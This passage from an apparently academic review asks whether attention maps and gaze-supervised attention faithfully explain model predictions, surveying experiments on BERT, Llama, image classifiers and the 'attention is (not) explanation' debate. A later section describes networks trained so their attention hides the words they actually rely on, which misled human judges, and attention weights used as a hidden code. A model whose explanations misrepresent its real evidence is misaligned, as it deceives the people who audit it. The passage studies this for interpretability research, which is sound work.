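The researchers then tested which words mattered to a model. They fed the words of each sentence to versions of BERT they had fine-tuned for the two tasks, a few at a time in the order given by each ranking. They recorded the probability of the correct label, which a good ranking raises with few words. The rankings from the two shallow networks worked best on both tasks, ahead of BERT's own attention flow. For sentiment, the convolutional network was more likely to put adjectives first, while most other rankings began with nouns. Human gaze did about as well as the E-Z Reader simulation on sentiment, and on relations it came directly behind the shallow networks.

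Attention flow was therefore the more plausible map by the standard of gaze, but it was less effective at finding words that change the output. Jacovi and Goldberg described this separation between plausibility and faithfulness, but the experiment supports it only for BERT, because it tested every ranking on BERT, including those from the shallow networks. The words that the convolutional network ranked highest were useful to BERT, but the test does not show whether the map was faithful to the convolutional network itself. The evidence about BERT is stronger, because a ranking from an unrelated network predicted what would change BERT's output better than a map of BERT's own attention did.

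Brandl and colleagues point to how widely each method spreads its scores, measured as entropy, which is low when a few words hold most of the weight. On the sentiment task, entropy was 3.57 bits for BERT's attention flow and 3.44 for gaze, close to the maximum of 4.09 for equal scores. The shallow networks had 2.93 and 2.16. People have to read most of a sentence to understand it, even when a single adjective decides the label, so a map that imitates their reading will give weight to many words the classifier does not need.

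Mouratidi and Poesio extended the comparison to Llama 3.1-8B, a model that generates text from left to right. They used the same eye-tracking dataset and preceded each sentence with instructions like those the participants had received. They fine-tuned neither model. The figures below are rank correlations averaged across six summaries of the eye movements. For raw attention, they come from the best layer.

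| Map | BERT, normal reading | BERT, search for a relation | Llama, normal reading | Llama, search for a relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.40 | close to normal reading |
| Attention flow | 0.74 | 0.62 | −0.11 | 0.05 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

Llama has 8 billion parameters and BERT has 110 million, but Llama resembles human readers less on every kind of map. Mouratidi and Poesio can't tell how much of the gap comes from size and how much from training. BERT learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, whereas Llama learned to predict the next word and can attend only to earlier ones. Attention flow may also work poorly for Llama, because the earliest words in a text collect attention simply by being available to all the later ones.

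BERT's raw attention matched gaze best in the first layer, where the model has done little to combine the meanings of words. Like gaze, that attention was higher for long and rare words. To see whether such properties explained the whole match, Mouratidi and Poesio predicted the eye movements from word length, frequency, surprisal and grammatical role, with and without the model's attention. Adding attention improved predictions on held-out data for all three BERT maps, and adding BERT's attention flow brought the explained share of the variation to about half. So attention holds some information about reading that simple word statistics do not capture. The analysis did not test whether any of the maps explain a model's output.

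### Image models without gaze training

In *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) compared saliency maps from three kinds of image classifier with eye-tracking data on birds, faces and chest X-rays. ResNet-50 is a convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small filters across the image. The vision transformer (ViT) applies attention to image patches. Vision Mamba processes the patches as a sequence and updates a running summary. The researchers trained all three on labels alone. The bird gaze came from Rong and colleagues' collection, and the face gaze came from 20 people who looked at 120 portraits without any task.

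| Model and type of map | Accuracy, birds | Correlation with gaze, birds | Accuracy, faces | Correlation with gaze, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 84.5% | 0.74 | 96.3% | 0.68 |
| Vision transformer, LRP | 87.6% | 0.60 | 97.9% | 0.46 |
| Vision Mamba, LRP | 84.3% | 0.13 | 97.2% | −0.11 |

Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the network's last set of image features, which gives a coarse map. Mamba identified birds as accurately as ResNet did, though its maps barely correlated with gaze. It did slightly better than ResNet on facial expressions, with maps that tended to highlight areas where people didn't look. A model's maps evidently don't have to resemble gaze for the model to be accurate. These results don't establish that Mamba uses different parts of the picture, because each type of network got its own explanation method. LRP produces fine-grained maps, while Grad-CAM's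 are broad, like gaze maps. Stefani and colleagues ran no deletion test, which might have shown whether Mamba's unusual maps reflected what the model used or were just inaccurate.

The explanation method can change the measured correlation with gaze even within one network. On the X-rays, where the gaze came from a single radiologist, ResNet's correlation with gaze was 0.15 using Grad-CAM and 0.35 using Score-CAM. Score-CAM weights the same image features as Grad-CAM, but by their effect on the output instead of by gradients.

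The X-ray results also depend heavily on the measure of agreement. Besides correlation, Stefani and colleagues used Jensen–Shannon similarity, which treats both maps as distributions and equals 1 when they are identical. Mamba scored 0.82 on this measure, the best of any model, but its correlation with gaze was −0.01. They conclude that Mamba found the right region and only got the intensities wrong. But when gaze is spread widely, a high similarity is weak evidence that a map found the right place. If people divide their gaze over four regions in the shares 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, a map that gives every region 0.25 has a similarity of 0.96. A map with the shares reversed still scores 0.85, although its correlation with gaze is −1.

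Freezing most of the vision transformer, so that training could hardly change it, raised its similarity to gaze on the X-rays from 0.48 to 0.65. A second measure, chi-square similarity, rose from 0.08 to 0.56. Both measures can be high for vague maps. The flat map in the example above would have a chi-square similarity of 0.89 out of a possible 1. The model's correlation with gaze fell from 0.16 to −0.04, and its accuracy fell from 81.3 to 73.8 percent, a difference of 8 images out of 107. Stefani and colleagues nevertheless suggest that freezing could give more meaningful explanations in medical imaging.

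Two other studies scored the same maps on both human agreement and deletion. *There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) introduced a method for vision transformers that multiplies attention by its gradients, combines the layers separately for each head, and keeps only unusually high values. It compared this method with six alternatives on 284 photographs of Mexican buildings, using gaze recorded while people identified the architectural style. The new method had both the highest correlation with gaze (0.49) and the best deletion score (0.28, where lower is better), and Grad-CAM had the worst of both (0.39 and 0.41). The main exception to this agreement between the two measures was AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, which came third on deletion and fifth on gaze.

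On 1,000 everyday scenes from a mouse-tracking dataset, all seven methods scored similarly on the deletion test, between 0.312 and 0.325. AttnLRP scored best, and it nearly tied with the new method for the highest correlation with the human maps.

The two standards agree most closely in *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025). Shen's method combines attention and gradients into one map for an entire written answer, and Shen tested it on Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 32 billion parameters. The human maps came from Das and colleagues' mouse-tracked collection. Shen kept questions with maps from at least three people and averaged those maps. For the deletion test, Shen removed the highest-ranked image patches first and tracked the probability the model still assigned to its original answer. The scores below cover removal of the top 15 percent of patches, on a scale where 1 means no loss.

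| Map | Rank correlation with human maps (higher is better) | Deletion score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GLIMPSE | 0.250 | 0.718 |
| Attention with gradients, last 12 layers | 0.171 | 0.802 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.020 | 0.872 |
| Raw attention | 0.015 | 0.813 |
| Attention rollout | −0.010 | 0.945 |
| Attention with gradients, all layers | −0.153 | 0.943 |
| Human maps themselves | – | 0.707 |

Methods that agreed better with people mostly did better on deletion as well. In the last row, which matters more for gaze supervision, removing the patches that people had uncovered lowered the model's confidence slightly more than removing the patches chosen by any explanation method. In this setting, people and the model depended on much the same parts of the image. The setting was favorable because Das and colleagues' participants knew the answer and uncovered what someone else would need to see,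 which eye-tracking during free viewing or reading does not capture.

The human and GLIMPSE maps also didn't match on some individual questions. The model correctly answered "clay" when asked what type of tennis court a photograph showed. The human map centered on the player, while the GLIMPSE map highlighted the orange surface and the lines. Shen argues that scoring explanations by their agreement with humans unfairly penalizes them when the model has found different but valid evidence, and that such agreement doesn't guarantee faithfulness.

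The two standards may agree so often because, in most photographs, people look at the main object and a competent classifier uses it. Any method that finds the object will then do well on both tests, and a noisy method will do badly on both. Ayyar and colleagues also tested a map consisting only of a blob in the center of the image. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, it scored 1.26 on a deletion measure, compared with 0.02 for random maps and 8.33 for their own method. A map that ignores both the image and the model can thus appear slightly faithful because of how people frame photographs.

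### Agreement after training on gaze

In all these comparisons, the models were trained without the human maps. Stefani and colleagues stress that because gaze never enters the loss in their study, any match with it comes from learning the task. Such a match can be weak evidence that the model and people use similar information. With gaze supervision, the match is no longer independent of the human data.

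Suppose people divide their gaze over three image patches in the shares 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and an untrained attention block gives the patches 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If overlap means the total share that the two maps have in common, it is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6. The divergence that Pani and Yang add to their loss is 0.585. After training, the attention weights might be 0.55, 0.32 and 0.13, which raises the overlap to 0.95 and lowers the divergence to 0.007. Both measures describe the same change, which the model was trained to make, so the higher overlap shows that training reduced the loss and is not a separate finding about interpretability.

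An increase in overlap on new images or videos shows that the attention block has learned to predict where people look in scenes it has not seen. Sood and colleagues' network for estimating reading times also predicts gaze, but its output doesn't explain how another network classifies a text. Whether the attention block does more than predict gaze depends on how the later layers use its weights, which an overlap score doesn't measure. The same applies to Salamatian and colleagues' chart models, whose gaze penalty acts only on early layers.

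Pani and Yang did find better task performance, which is separate evidence. They trained models on first-person video to describe what the camera wearer was doing or about to do. A second network scored each description by how close its meaning was to a reference text that GPT-4V had written from the video frames. Gaze supervision improved these scores by up to 11 percent for future actions and around 7 percent for current ones, compared with training without gaze. In one example, the gaze-trained model correctly predicted that the person would pick up chocolate, while the model trained without gaze predicted a drink.

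Gaze supervision evidently improved the output, so the rest of the model must have used the attention block. But the model could have improved either because it relies on what people looked at or because any pressure to concentrate its attention would have helped. Pushing attention harder toward gaze did not always help, since the largest weight Pani and Yang tried on the gaze term worked less well than a moderate one.

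Based on their 2022 results, Brandl and colleagues suggested training attention flow to match gaze instead of training the raw attention weights, since flow correlates with gaze much better. This would at least take account of how information moves through the layers. But BERT's flow already resembled gaze without this training, and it was still worse than a shallow network's ranking at finding the words that changed BERT's answer. Training flow to match gaze more closely would increase that resemblance, but the loss would have no term for finding those words better.

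## Experiments on whether attention weights explain predictions

Most gaze supervision changes a model's attention weights, so the resulting attention map can explain a prediction only if attention weights can explain predictions at all. Two papers with opposing titles began a long dispute about this in 2019. Both sides designed their tests for networks trained on labels alone, but the tests would also work on gaze-trained attention.

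### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set out two expectations for a faithful attention map. Its weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. Their main network, like Barrett and colleagues' classifier, processes the text in both directions before applying attention. It uses a BiLSTM, a pair of networks that go through the words one at a time and carry forward information about the words already processed. For comparison, they trained a simpler network, the averaging encoder, which processes each word on its own, so its vector for "good" contains no information about a "not" beside it.

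They compared attention with two measures of word importance. Gradient importance is gradient saliency computed with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out importance is the change in the output after deleting a word. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.40 means that the rankings agree on 70 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. Ranges in the table cover the two classes of a dataset.

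| Dataset | Gradients, BiLSTM | Gradients, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| Whole film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

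Attention agreed much better with gradients in the averaging encoder than in the BiLSTM. Jain and Wallace suspect that this is because the BiLSTM mixes information from different words.

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that noise may lower these figures, because τ counts every pair of words, including pairs of irrelevant words whose order means nothing. But the same noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. Gradients still agreed with leave-one-out better than attention did, by more than 0.2 on average, with one dataset as an exception.

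Another objection, made by Neely and colleagues and summarized in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023), is that using agreement as a test assumes one of the methods is nearly right. They found little correlation among a range of methods, so a low τ between attention and gradients may reflect a fault in either. The objection has less force against leave-one-out, which records what the network does when a word is missing. But leave-one-out can miss the importance of redundant words. If a review calls a film both "dull" and "boring", deleting either word alone may change the prediction little.

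### Shuffled and adversarial weights

To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network and its word vectors fixed and changed only the attention weights, shuffling them 100 times for each text and taking the median change in the output. In one negative film review, the attention map suggested that "waste" was largely responsible for the network's output of 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. Shuffling the weights changed that output by a median of only 0.006.

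They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals but change the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For the same review, they found weights that emphasized "was" instead of "waste" and left the output at 0.01. They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 to about 0.69. For many texts, the divergence between the adversarial and original weights was close to the maximum.

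Hospital records that the network classified as diabetic were an exception. Moving the weights changed those predictions, probably because a few words are almost certain signs of diabetes.

Shuffling attention weights usually has little effect, probably because attention takes a weighted average of vectors that are often similar. Suppose the final layer uses one number from each word's vector, and for three words those numbers are 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1. Any weighted average of them lies between 1.9 and 2.1, so shuffling the weights barely changes the result. If the numbers were 4, 0 and −1, shuffling could change the decision.

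Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, showed that the vectors an LSTM produces for the words in a text are similar. They measured the average cosine between each word's vector and the mean of all the vectors in the text, which is 1 when every vector points the same way. The average was 0.69 on whole film reviews, compared with 0.08 for vectors pointing in random directions. The attention maps were also implausible. On Yelp reviews, punctuation made up 11 percent of the text but received 28.6 percent of the attention.

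They then added this similarity to the loss as a penalty, so that the network learned more varied vectors. On the film reviews, the similarity fell to 0.08 and accuracy fell from 89.5 to 88.5 percent. Shuffling the weights now affected the predictions, and attention correlated better with gradients. People also preferred the new attention maps as explanations in 72 percent of the Yelp samples, so the maps had become more plausible without any human cue in training.

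A gaze penalty on attention has no term that keeps the word vectors distinct. If the vectors for "service" and "dreadful" contain nearly the same information, the penalty could move weight from "service" to "dreadful" and hardly change the prediction.

### The case for attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed the experiments with replaced weights. They first objected that attention can't be separated from the rest of the model. A network learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters, but Jain and Wallace searched for new weights separately for each text and never showed that any trained network would produce them.

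The second objection is that another explanation doesn't make the first one wrong. An average IMDB review has 179 words, and a classifier combines their 179 weights into a single output, so many combinations will give the same result. This objection is fair when a review states its complaint in two places, but less convincing when the alternative map highlights "was". The vector at "was" may well contain the information from "waste", in which case the new weights give weight to a vector the classifier can use, but a person reading the map would see an irrelevant word.

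Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed several tests of their own. In the simplest, they set all attention weights to the same value and retrained the rest of the network. They measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed cases and false alarms. On the diabetes records, F1 was 0.775 with learned weights and 0.706 with equal ones, so learned attention improved performance. On SST, the scores were 0.831 and 0.822, and on two news datasets the difference was smaller still. They dropped the news datasets because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and kept SST as a borderline case.

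They also trained the same network from eight random starting points. The attention weights were similar across runs on SST but varied widely for records without diabetes. This variation makes it less remarkable that Jain and Wallace found weights far from the original ones for those records. But it also means that one network's attention map may be a poor guide to another network with the same design and training data.

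To meet their own first objection, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete adversarial network with the loss

L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

TVD is the difference between the adversary's predictions, ŷₐ, and those of the original network, ŷ_b. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their attention weights, αₐ and α_b, and the minus sign rewards the adversary for moving its weights away from the original's. On IMDB, one adversary had an F1 of 0.906, compared with the original's 0.902, and the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between their weights was 0.405. A trained network can therefore make nearly the same predictions with clearly different attention, although the differences were less extreme than in the text-by-text search. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that this should worry anyone who treats attention as the one faithful account of a prediction.

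In their last test, they checked whether the original weights contain information that the adversary's weights lack. They trained a simple network that processes each word without its context and gave it fixed attention weights, which they called guides, from another source. The table shows the F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
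| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the simple network did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. On SST and IMDB, it did worse with the adversary's weights than with equal weights. The diabetes comparison is harder to interpret because the adversary that supplied the weights was a weaker classifier, with an F1 of 0.690. On IMDB, the adversary had an F1 of 0.905, so the gap between 0.905 and 0.700 there does come from the weights.

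These scores are good evidence that ordinary attention learns which words matter for the task. But the test measures how useful the words are to a second network that can't use context. The LSTM may attend to informative words and still base its decision on information that their vectors picked up from other words.

### Erasing the weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested the network that produced the weights. They set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the classification changed. They asked only whether a large weight marks an important vector, whatever that vector contains, which avoids part of the dispute about words and vectors. They used topic classification and three collections of reviews, with five or ten classes each.

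Removing the vector with the highest weight nearly always changed the output at least as much as removing a random one, but it rarely changed the decision. In networks that first summarize each sentence and then apply attention to the sentences, erasing the top sentence changed the classification in only about 9 to 14 percent of documents. This is partly because documents repeat information. For example, several sentences may reveal that a question is about sports. Serrano and Smith still found the result surprising, because these networks usually applied attention to ten or fewer sentences.

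They then erased vectors one at a time, starting from the top of a ranking, until the decision changed. A good ranking should require few removals. Ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight usually required fewer than ranking by the weights themselves. In every network that mixed context into its vectors, the gradient ranking required fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention ranking did. In networks that applied attention to all the words of a document at once, they often had to remove most of the weights before the decision changed.

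The amount of mixing mattered here too. Decisions changed after far fewer removals when each vector drew on only a few neighboring words, and after even fewer when there was no mixing. Without mixing, attention ranked the vectors about as well as gradients did, or better.

An apparently contrary result fits this pattern. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) measured how much information the vectors contain about the model's output. A BiLSTM with the type of attention that Jain and Wallace mainly used did best, consistently giving higher weights to more informative vectors. Both findings about the BiLSTM can be right, because Wen and colleagues examined vectors while Jain and Wallace examined words. Wen and colleagues also pooled vectors by attention rank over a whole test set, so their result describes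 an average tendency and doesn't establish that the map of any particular text is correct.

### Many heads and layers

Transformers add more steps between a weight and its effect. Abnar and Zuidema had already found that raw last-layer weights were a poor guide to which words mattered. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) disputes even the assumption that a position in a deep layer still represents the word that entered there. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites early experiments in which researchers could remove some heads with high average weights with almost no loss in performance, while some less prominent heads were essential.

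Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, explain part of the problem with the geometry of a single layer. A head multiplies each attention weight by a value vector, the information that the token passes on, and adds up the results. They define the contribution of token j to the output at position i as

cᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ × (‖vⱼ‖ / ‖oᵢ‖) × cos(oᵢ, vⱼ)

where α is the attention weight, v the value vector and o the layer's output. The second factor compares the lengths of the two vectors, and the cosine is negative if the token pushes against the output. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.7 and a value of −0.2, and another has 0.3 and 2, with plain numbers in place of vectors. The output is −0.14 + 0.60 = 0.46. The second token contributes 0.60/0.46 = 1.30 and the first −0.30, although the first received most of the attention.

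Language models often give the first token of a text a large share of attention, though it contributes little. Cunningham and Cirone excluded such tokens and tested the effect of removing others in four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. They ranked the tokens in four ways and measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency by how well the model could still predict text. Raw attention weights gave the worst rankings. Including the length of the value vectors improved them, and including their direction improved them most.

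Attention weights can be much more informative when researchers know how much weight to give each head. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, gave every head its own coefficient and scored a piece of text by the weighted sum of the attention it received. To find the coefficients, they removed random parts of each of 2,000 training texts 32 times and fitted the weighted sum to the resulting changes in the model's answers. On new texts, the method predicted the effects of removal about as well as methods that test many removals on every text. Averaging the heads worked much less well, and quite poorly for the model Phi-3.5-mini.

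In one example, the model had to find a player's shortest field goal in a football report. A head in layer 19 attended to the three distances in the answer (27, 21 and 25 yards), while two other heads attended to seemingly unrelated words. Salamatian and colleagues apply their gaze penalty to the average of many heads, so it could leave the heads that matter most for the answer unchanged.

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses the same approach for image regions, with a separate feature for every head. The method learns only from examples the model answered correctly, so it may explain mistakes less reliably. Both methods get their training signal by intervening on the model itself, and a gaze map can't supply that signal.

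An experiment by Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, is more like gaze supervision. They added a constant to the attention scores of small language models to increase attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation. Attention to these tokens rose by 16 to 24 percent, but predictions from GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model did not improve. A larger Llama model seemed to get slightly worse, and for a fourth model the gains and losses roughly canceled out.

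Inserting commas at likely clause boundaries did improve predictions, so the tokens themselves mattered. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens affect predictions through the information in their vectors rather than the amount of attention they receive. The evidence is thin because they ran the Llama models with only two random seeds and confirmed the rise in attention only over short distances. They also changed the models after training, whereas gaze supervision lets the rest of the network adapt during training.

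### Applying the tests to gaze-trained attention

Gaze supervision uses much the same form of loss as Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary. In both, one part of the loss keeps the predictions good and another moves the attention weights. The adversary's loss moves them away from an earlier network's weights, while gaze supervision moves them toward human gaze. If a gaze-trained network predicts as well as an ordinary one but has a very different attention map, it may have come to rely on different words, or it may have rearranged its weights over vectors that contain much the same information.

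By Wiegreffe and Pinter's standards, a researcher should first compare the network with one whose attention weights are all equal, to confirm that the task needs attention. On SST, for example, learned weights added only 0.009 to F1, so a gaze-trained network could match an ordinary one whatever its attention map looked like. Gaze training should also change the map more than a different random starting point changes an ordinary network's map.

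A researcher would run Jain and Wallace's tests before and after gaze training. If the attention map has become more faithful, its τ with leave-one-out importance should rise along with its match to gaze, and shuffling the weights should change predictions more than before. In Serrano and Smith's test, erasing the words with the highest gaze-trained weights should change the decision after fewer removals than before. In a transformer, the researcher would also have to check the value vectors and the individual heads, because a penalty on the weights constrains neither.

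Researchers could use the fixed-weights diagnostic to test gaze directly. They would scale each text's gaze map to sum to 1, use it as the fixed weights of the context-free network, and compare the results with those from equal weights and from an ordinary LSTM's weights. They could also compare gaze with weights based only on word length and rarity, since gaze depends heavily on both. If gaze did no better than these weights, readers' attention to the meaning of the text would have added nothing for this task.

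Wiegreffe and Pinter did not include gaze among their guides. Rong and colleagues' bird classifiers, trained only on the most-viewed pixels, are a similar test for images. For text, the diagnostic needs gaze recordings for the labeled texts used in training and testing. Brandl and colleagues' eye-tracking data cover only 400 film-review sentences. On SST, the LSTM's weights beat equal weights by 0.012. An accuracy difference of that size would amount to about five sentences out of 400. Predicted gaze would allow a larger test, but a poor result could then be due to errors in the predictions of gaze.

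Even a clear success would show only that people look at words useful for the task, not that a gaze-trained network uses those words.

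## Why a model can match gaze without using what people looked at

A gaze penalty measures the weight a network gives a word, not the word's effect on the output. Even on a two-word review, a network can reduce the penalty to zero and still rely on a word that people barely looked at.

### A two-word example

Suppose a review reads "Dull Spielberg", and readers spend 0.9 of their time on "dull" and 0.1 on "Spielberg". Most training reviews that mention Spielberg are positive, so the network has learned to rely on the name, a shortcut that works for many reviews but fails on this one. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each word's vector be a single number, 0 for "dull" and +2 for "Spielberg". The output is the attention-weighted sum of these numbers, and a positive output means a positive classification.

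Before gaze training, the network puts all its attention on "Spielberg" and outputs 2. If the gaze penalty moved the weights to 0.9 on "dull" and 0.1 on "Spielberg" and nothing else changed, the output would fall to 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and the network would do worse on all the reviews where the name is a good predictor. But an encoder that reads the sentence in both directions can copy the +2 from "Spielberg" into the vector at "dull". The output is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 2. Any two weights that add up to 1 give the same result, so the weights can match gaze exactly, with zero gaze loss, even though deleting "dull" still doesn't change the output.

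The same construction works for any classifier, provided the encoder is powerful enough to compute both the classifier's output and what it needs to predict gaze. Let f(x) be the classifier's output for the text x, and let the encoder store f(x) in every word's vector, alongside the information for predicting gaze. The weighted sum is then f(x), because the weights add up to 1. The gaze loss is zero, so the total loss is the classifier's label error. A classifier that relies on "dull" and one that relies on "Spielberg" have the same gaze loss, so the gaze term gives no reason to prefer either.

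Forbidding copying does not solve the problem. If "dull" keeps its value of 0 and the value of "Spielberg" grows to 20, the output is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 20 = 2 again. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) criticizes the usual reading of attention maps because a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 adds twice as much to the sum as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

The two solutions react differently to tests. In the table, a word that remains alone after a deletion gets all the attention.

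| | Copied value | Enlarged value |
|---|---|---|
| Values at "dull" and "Spielberg" | 2 and 2 | 0 and 20 |
| Output with gaze-like weights | 2 | 2 |
| Output after swapping the two weights | 2 | 18 |
| Output after deleting "dull" | 2 | 20 |
| Output after deleting "Spielberg" | 0 | 0 |

Jain and Wallace's shuffling test would detect the problem with the copied value, since changing the weights makes no difference to the output. With the enlarged value, the attention map is just as wrong, but the output depends heavily on the weights, which would normally count in the map's favor. Cunningham and Cirone's contribution formula correctly assigns the whole output to "Spielberg" when the value is enlarged, but when the value is copied it returns 0.9 and 0.1, which is the gaze map. Deleting the words shows that the map is wrong in both cases.

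A network can also encode information in its attention weights. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, trained a classifier on film reviews but let it attend only to the first five words and to four filler tokens, "A" to "D", that appeared in every text. The component that set the attention weights had access to the whole review. In the simpler of their two networks, "A" received 68 percent of the attention in positive reviews, while "B", "C" and "D" together received 93 percent in negative ones. The fillers contain no information about the film, so the later layers were evidently using which filler received attention as a code for the label.

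A gaze penalty would prevent such an extreme pattern, but a small deviation from gaze can carry the same code. Suppose the values are 0 for "dull" and 100 for "Spielberg", and the classifier subtracts 11 from their weighted sum. A weight of 0.10 on "Spielberg" gives an output of −1, and a weight of 0.12 gives +1. The second set of weights differs from the gaze map by only 0.02 on each word, which adds 0.0008 to a squared-error penalty.

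### Networks trained to look away from words they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that ordinary training finds solutions like these. They used no human cue. For each task they chose a set of words that the network needed, and added a penalty on the total attention A that those words received:

L = L_task − λ log(1 − A)

The penalty is zero when the words get no attention and grows without limit as A approaches 1.

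In the first task, the network had to identify the gender of the person in a Wikipedia biography. Pruthi and colleagues had assigned the labels from the pronouns alone, so the pronouns were the words it needed. In the second, the network had to tell surgeons from other physicians. The researchers had removed most female surgeons and most male non-surgeons from the data so that gender words would help. For the third, they attached the opening sentence of a random Wikipedia article to each film review and penalized attention to the entire review. The table gives results for λ = 0.1. The embedding network applies attention directly to the words, without first mixing information between them.

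| Task and network | Accuracy without the needed words | Ordinary training: accuracy (attention on them) | With the penalty: accuracy (attention on them) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, BiLSTM | 63.3% | 100% (96.8%) | 100% (under 0.000001%) |
| Gender, embedding network | 66.8% | 100% (99.2%) | 99.4% (3.4%) |
| Occupation, BiLSTM | 93.3% | 96.4% (50.3%) | 96.4% (0.08%) |
| Sentiment, BERT | 50.4% | 90.8% (59.0%) | 90.9% (under 0.01%) |
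| Sentiment, BiLSTM | 49.1% | 76.9% (77.7%) | 60.6% (0.04%) |

In the first four rows, the penalized networks scored higher than they could have without the needed words, clearly higher in the occupation task and far higher in the others, so they must still have been using those words.

To find the mechanism, Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on pronouns to exactly zero in the trained gender classifiers. The BiLSTM still classified more than 99 percent of biographies correctly, so it had copied information about the pronouns into the vectors of other words. The embedding network can't move information between words before attention, and its accuracy dropped to about 50 percent. It had instead made its pronoun vectors considerably longer during training, which the BiLSTM had not done.

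The altered maps also misled people. Three graduate students each judged 50 occupation predictions per type of attention map. With ordinary attention, they thought gender had influenced 66 percent of the predictions. With the penalized attention, they thought it had influenced none, although that network also relied on gender.

These results show that a penalty on attention can leave the evidence a network uses unchanged, but not how often this would happen with gaze supervision, because Pruthi and colleagues chose words that the network needed. A gaze penalty usually pulls attention toward words that are at least somewhat informative, and using those words may be the easiest solution for the network to learn.

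### What makes a faithful solution more likely

Training gives one reason to expect this. For a given gradient at the weighted sum, the derivative of the label error with respect to a word's vector is proportional to that word's attention weight. If "dull" has a weight of 0.9 and "Spielberg" 0.1, the error signal is nine times as strong at "dull". If "dull" predicts the label by itself, the network will tend to learn that sooner. In a BiLSTM, however, the strong signal at "dull" can also train the encoder to carry information about "Spielberg" into the vector for "dull".

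In the last row of the table, the penalty did lower accuracy. The BiLSTM's score on sentiment fell by 16 points, and the embedding network also lost accuracy when λ was 1. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that these networks were too small to keep attention away from the review and still classify it. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary also failed to match the most extreme attention maps. But BERT kept attention away from the review and still classified its sentiment, even though Pruthi and colleagues had blocked information from passing between the review and the added sentence. The networks now in use are much larger than BERT, so limited capacity is unlikely to prevent their attention from misrepresenting what they use.

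Researchers can instead restrict mixing. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, rewrote the output of a BiLSTM classifier in a way that shows why mixing matters. If W and b are the parameters of the final layer, then

W(Σ aᵢhᵢ) + b = Σ aᵢ(Whᵢ + b)

because the weights add up to 1. The output is thus an average of the scores that each word's vector would receive alone. When they computed these scores for an ordinary network, most words in a sentence, including neutral ones, gave nearly the same prediction as the whole sentence.

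Tutek and Šnajder then added a penalty on the squared distance between each word's vector and its embedding, the vector it had before the network mixed in information from other words. On sentences from film reviews, F1 barely changed, from 84.2 to 83.5 percent, but shuffling the attention weights now lowered it by 18.0 points instead of 5.0. Adding layers to networks without the penalty had the opposite effect, and with three BiLSTM layers, shuffling lowered F1 by only 0.7 points. They say the penalty makes attention more faithful but is not sufficient.

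Mohankumar and colleagues used a weaker safeguard, which only made the vectors different from one another. It helped in practice, raising the share of attention on a small set of words that were enough for the prediction from 35 to 62 percent on the same film-review sentences. But the vectors (2, 50) and (2, −50), for example, point in almost opposite directions, and if the network's final layer reads only the first number, any attention weights still give an output of 2.

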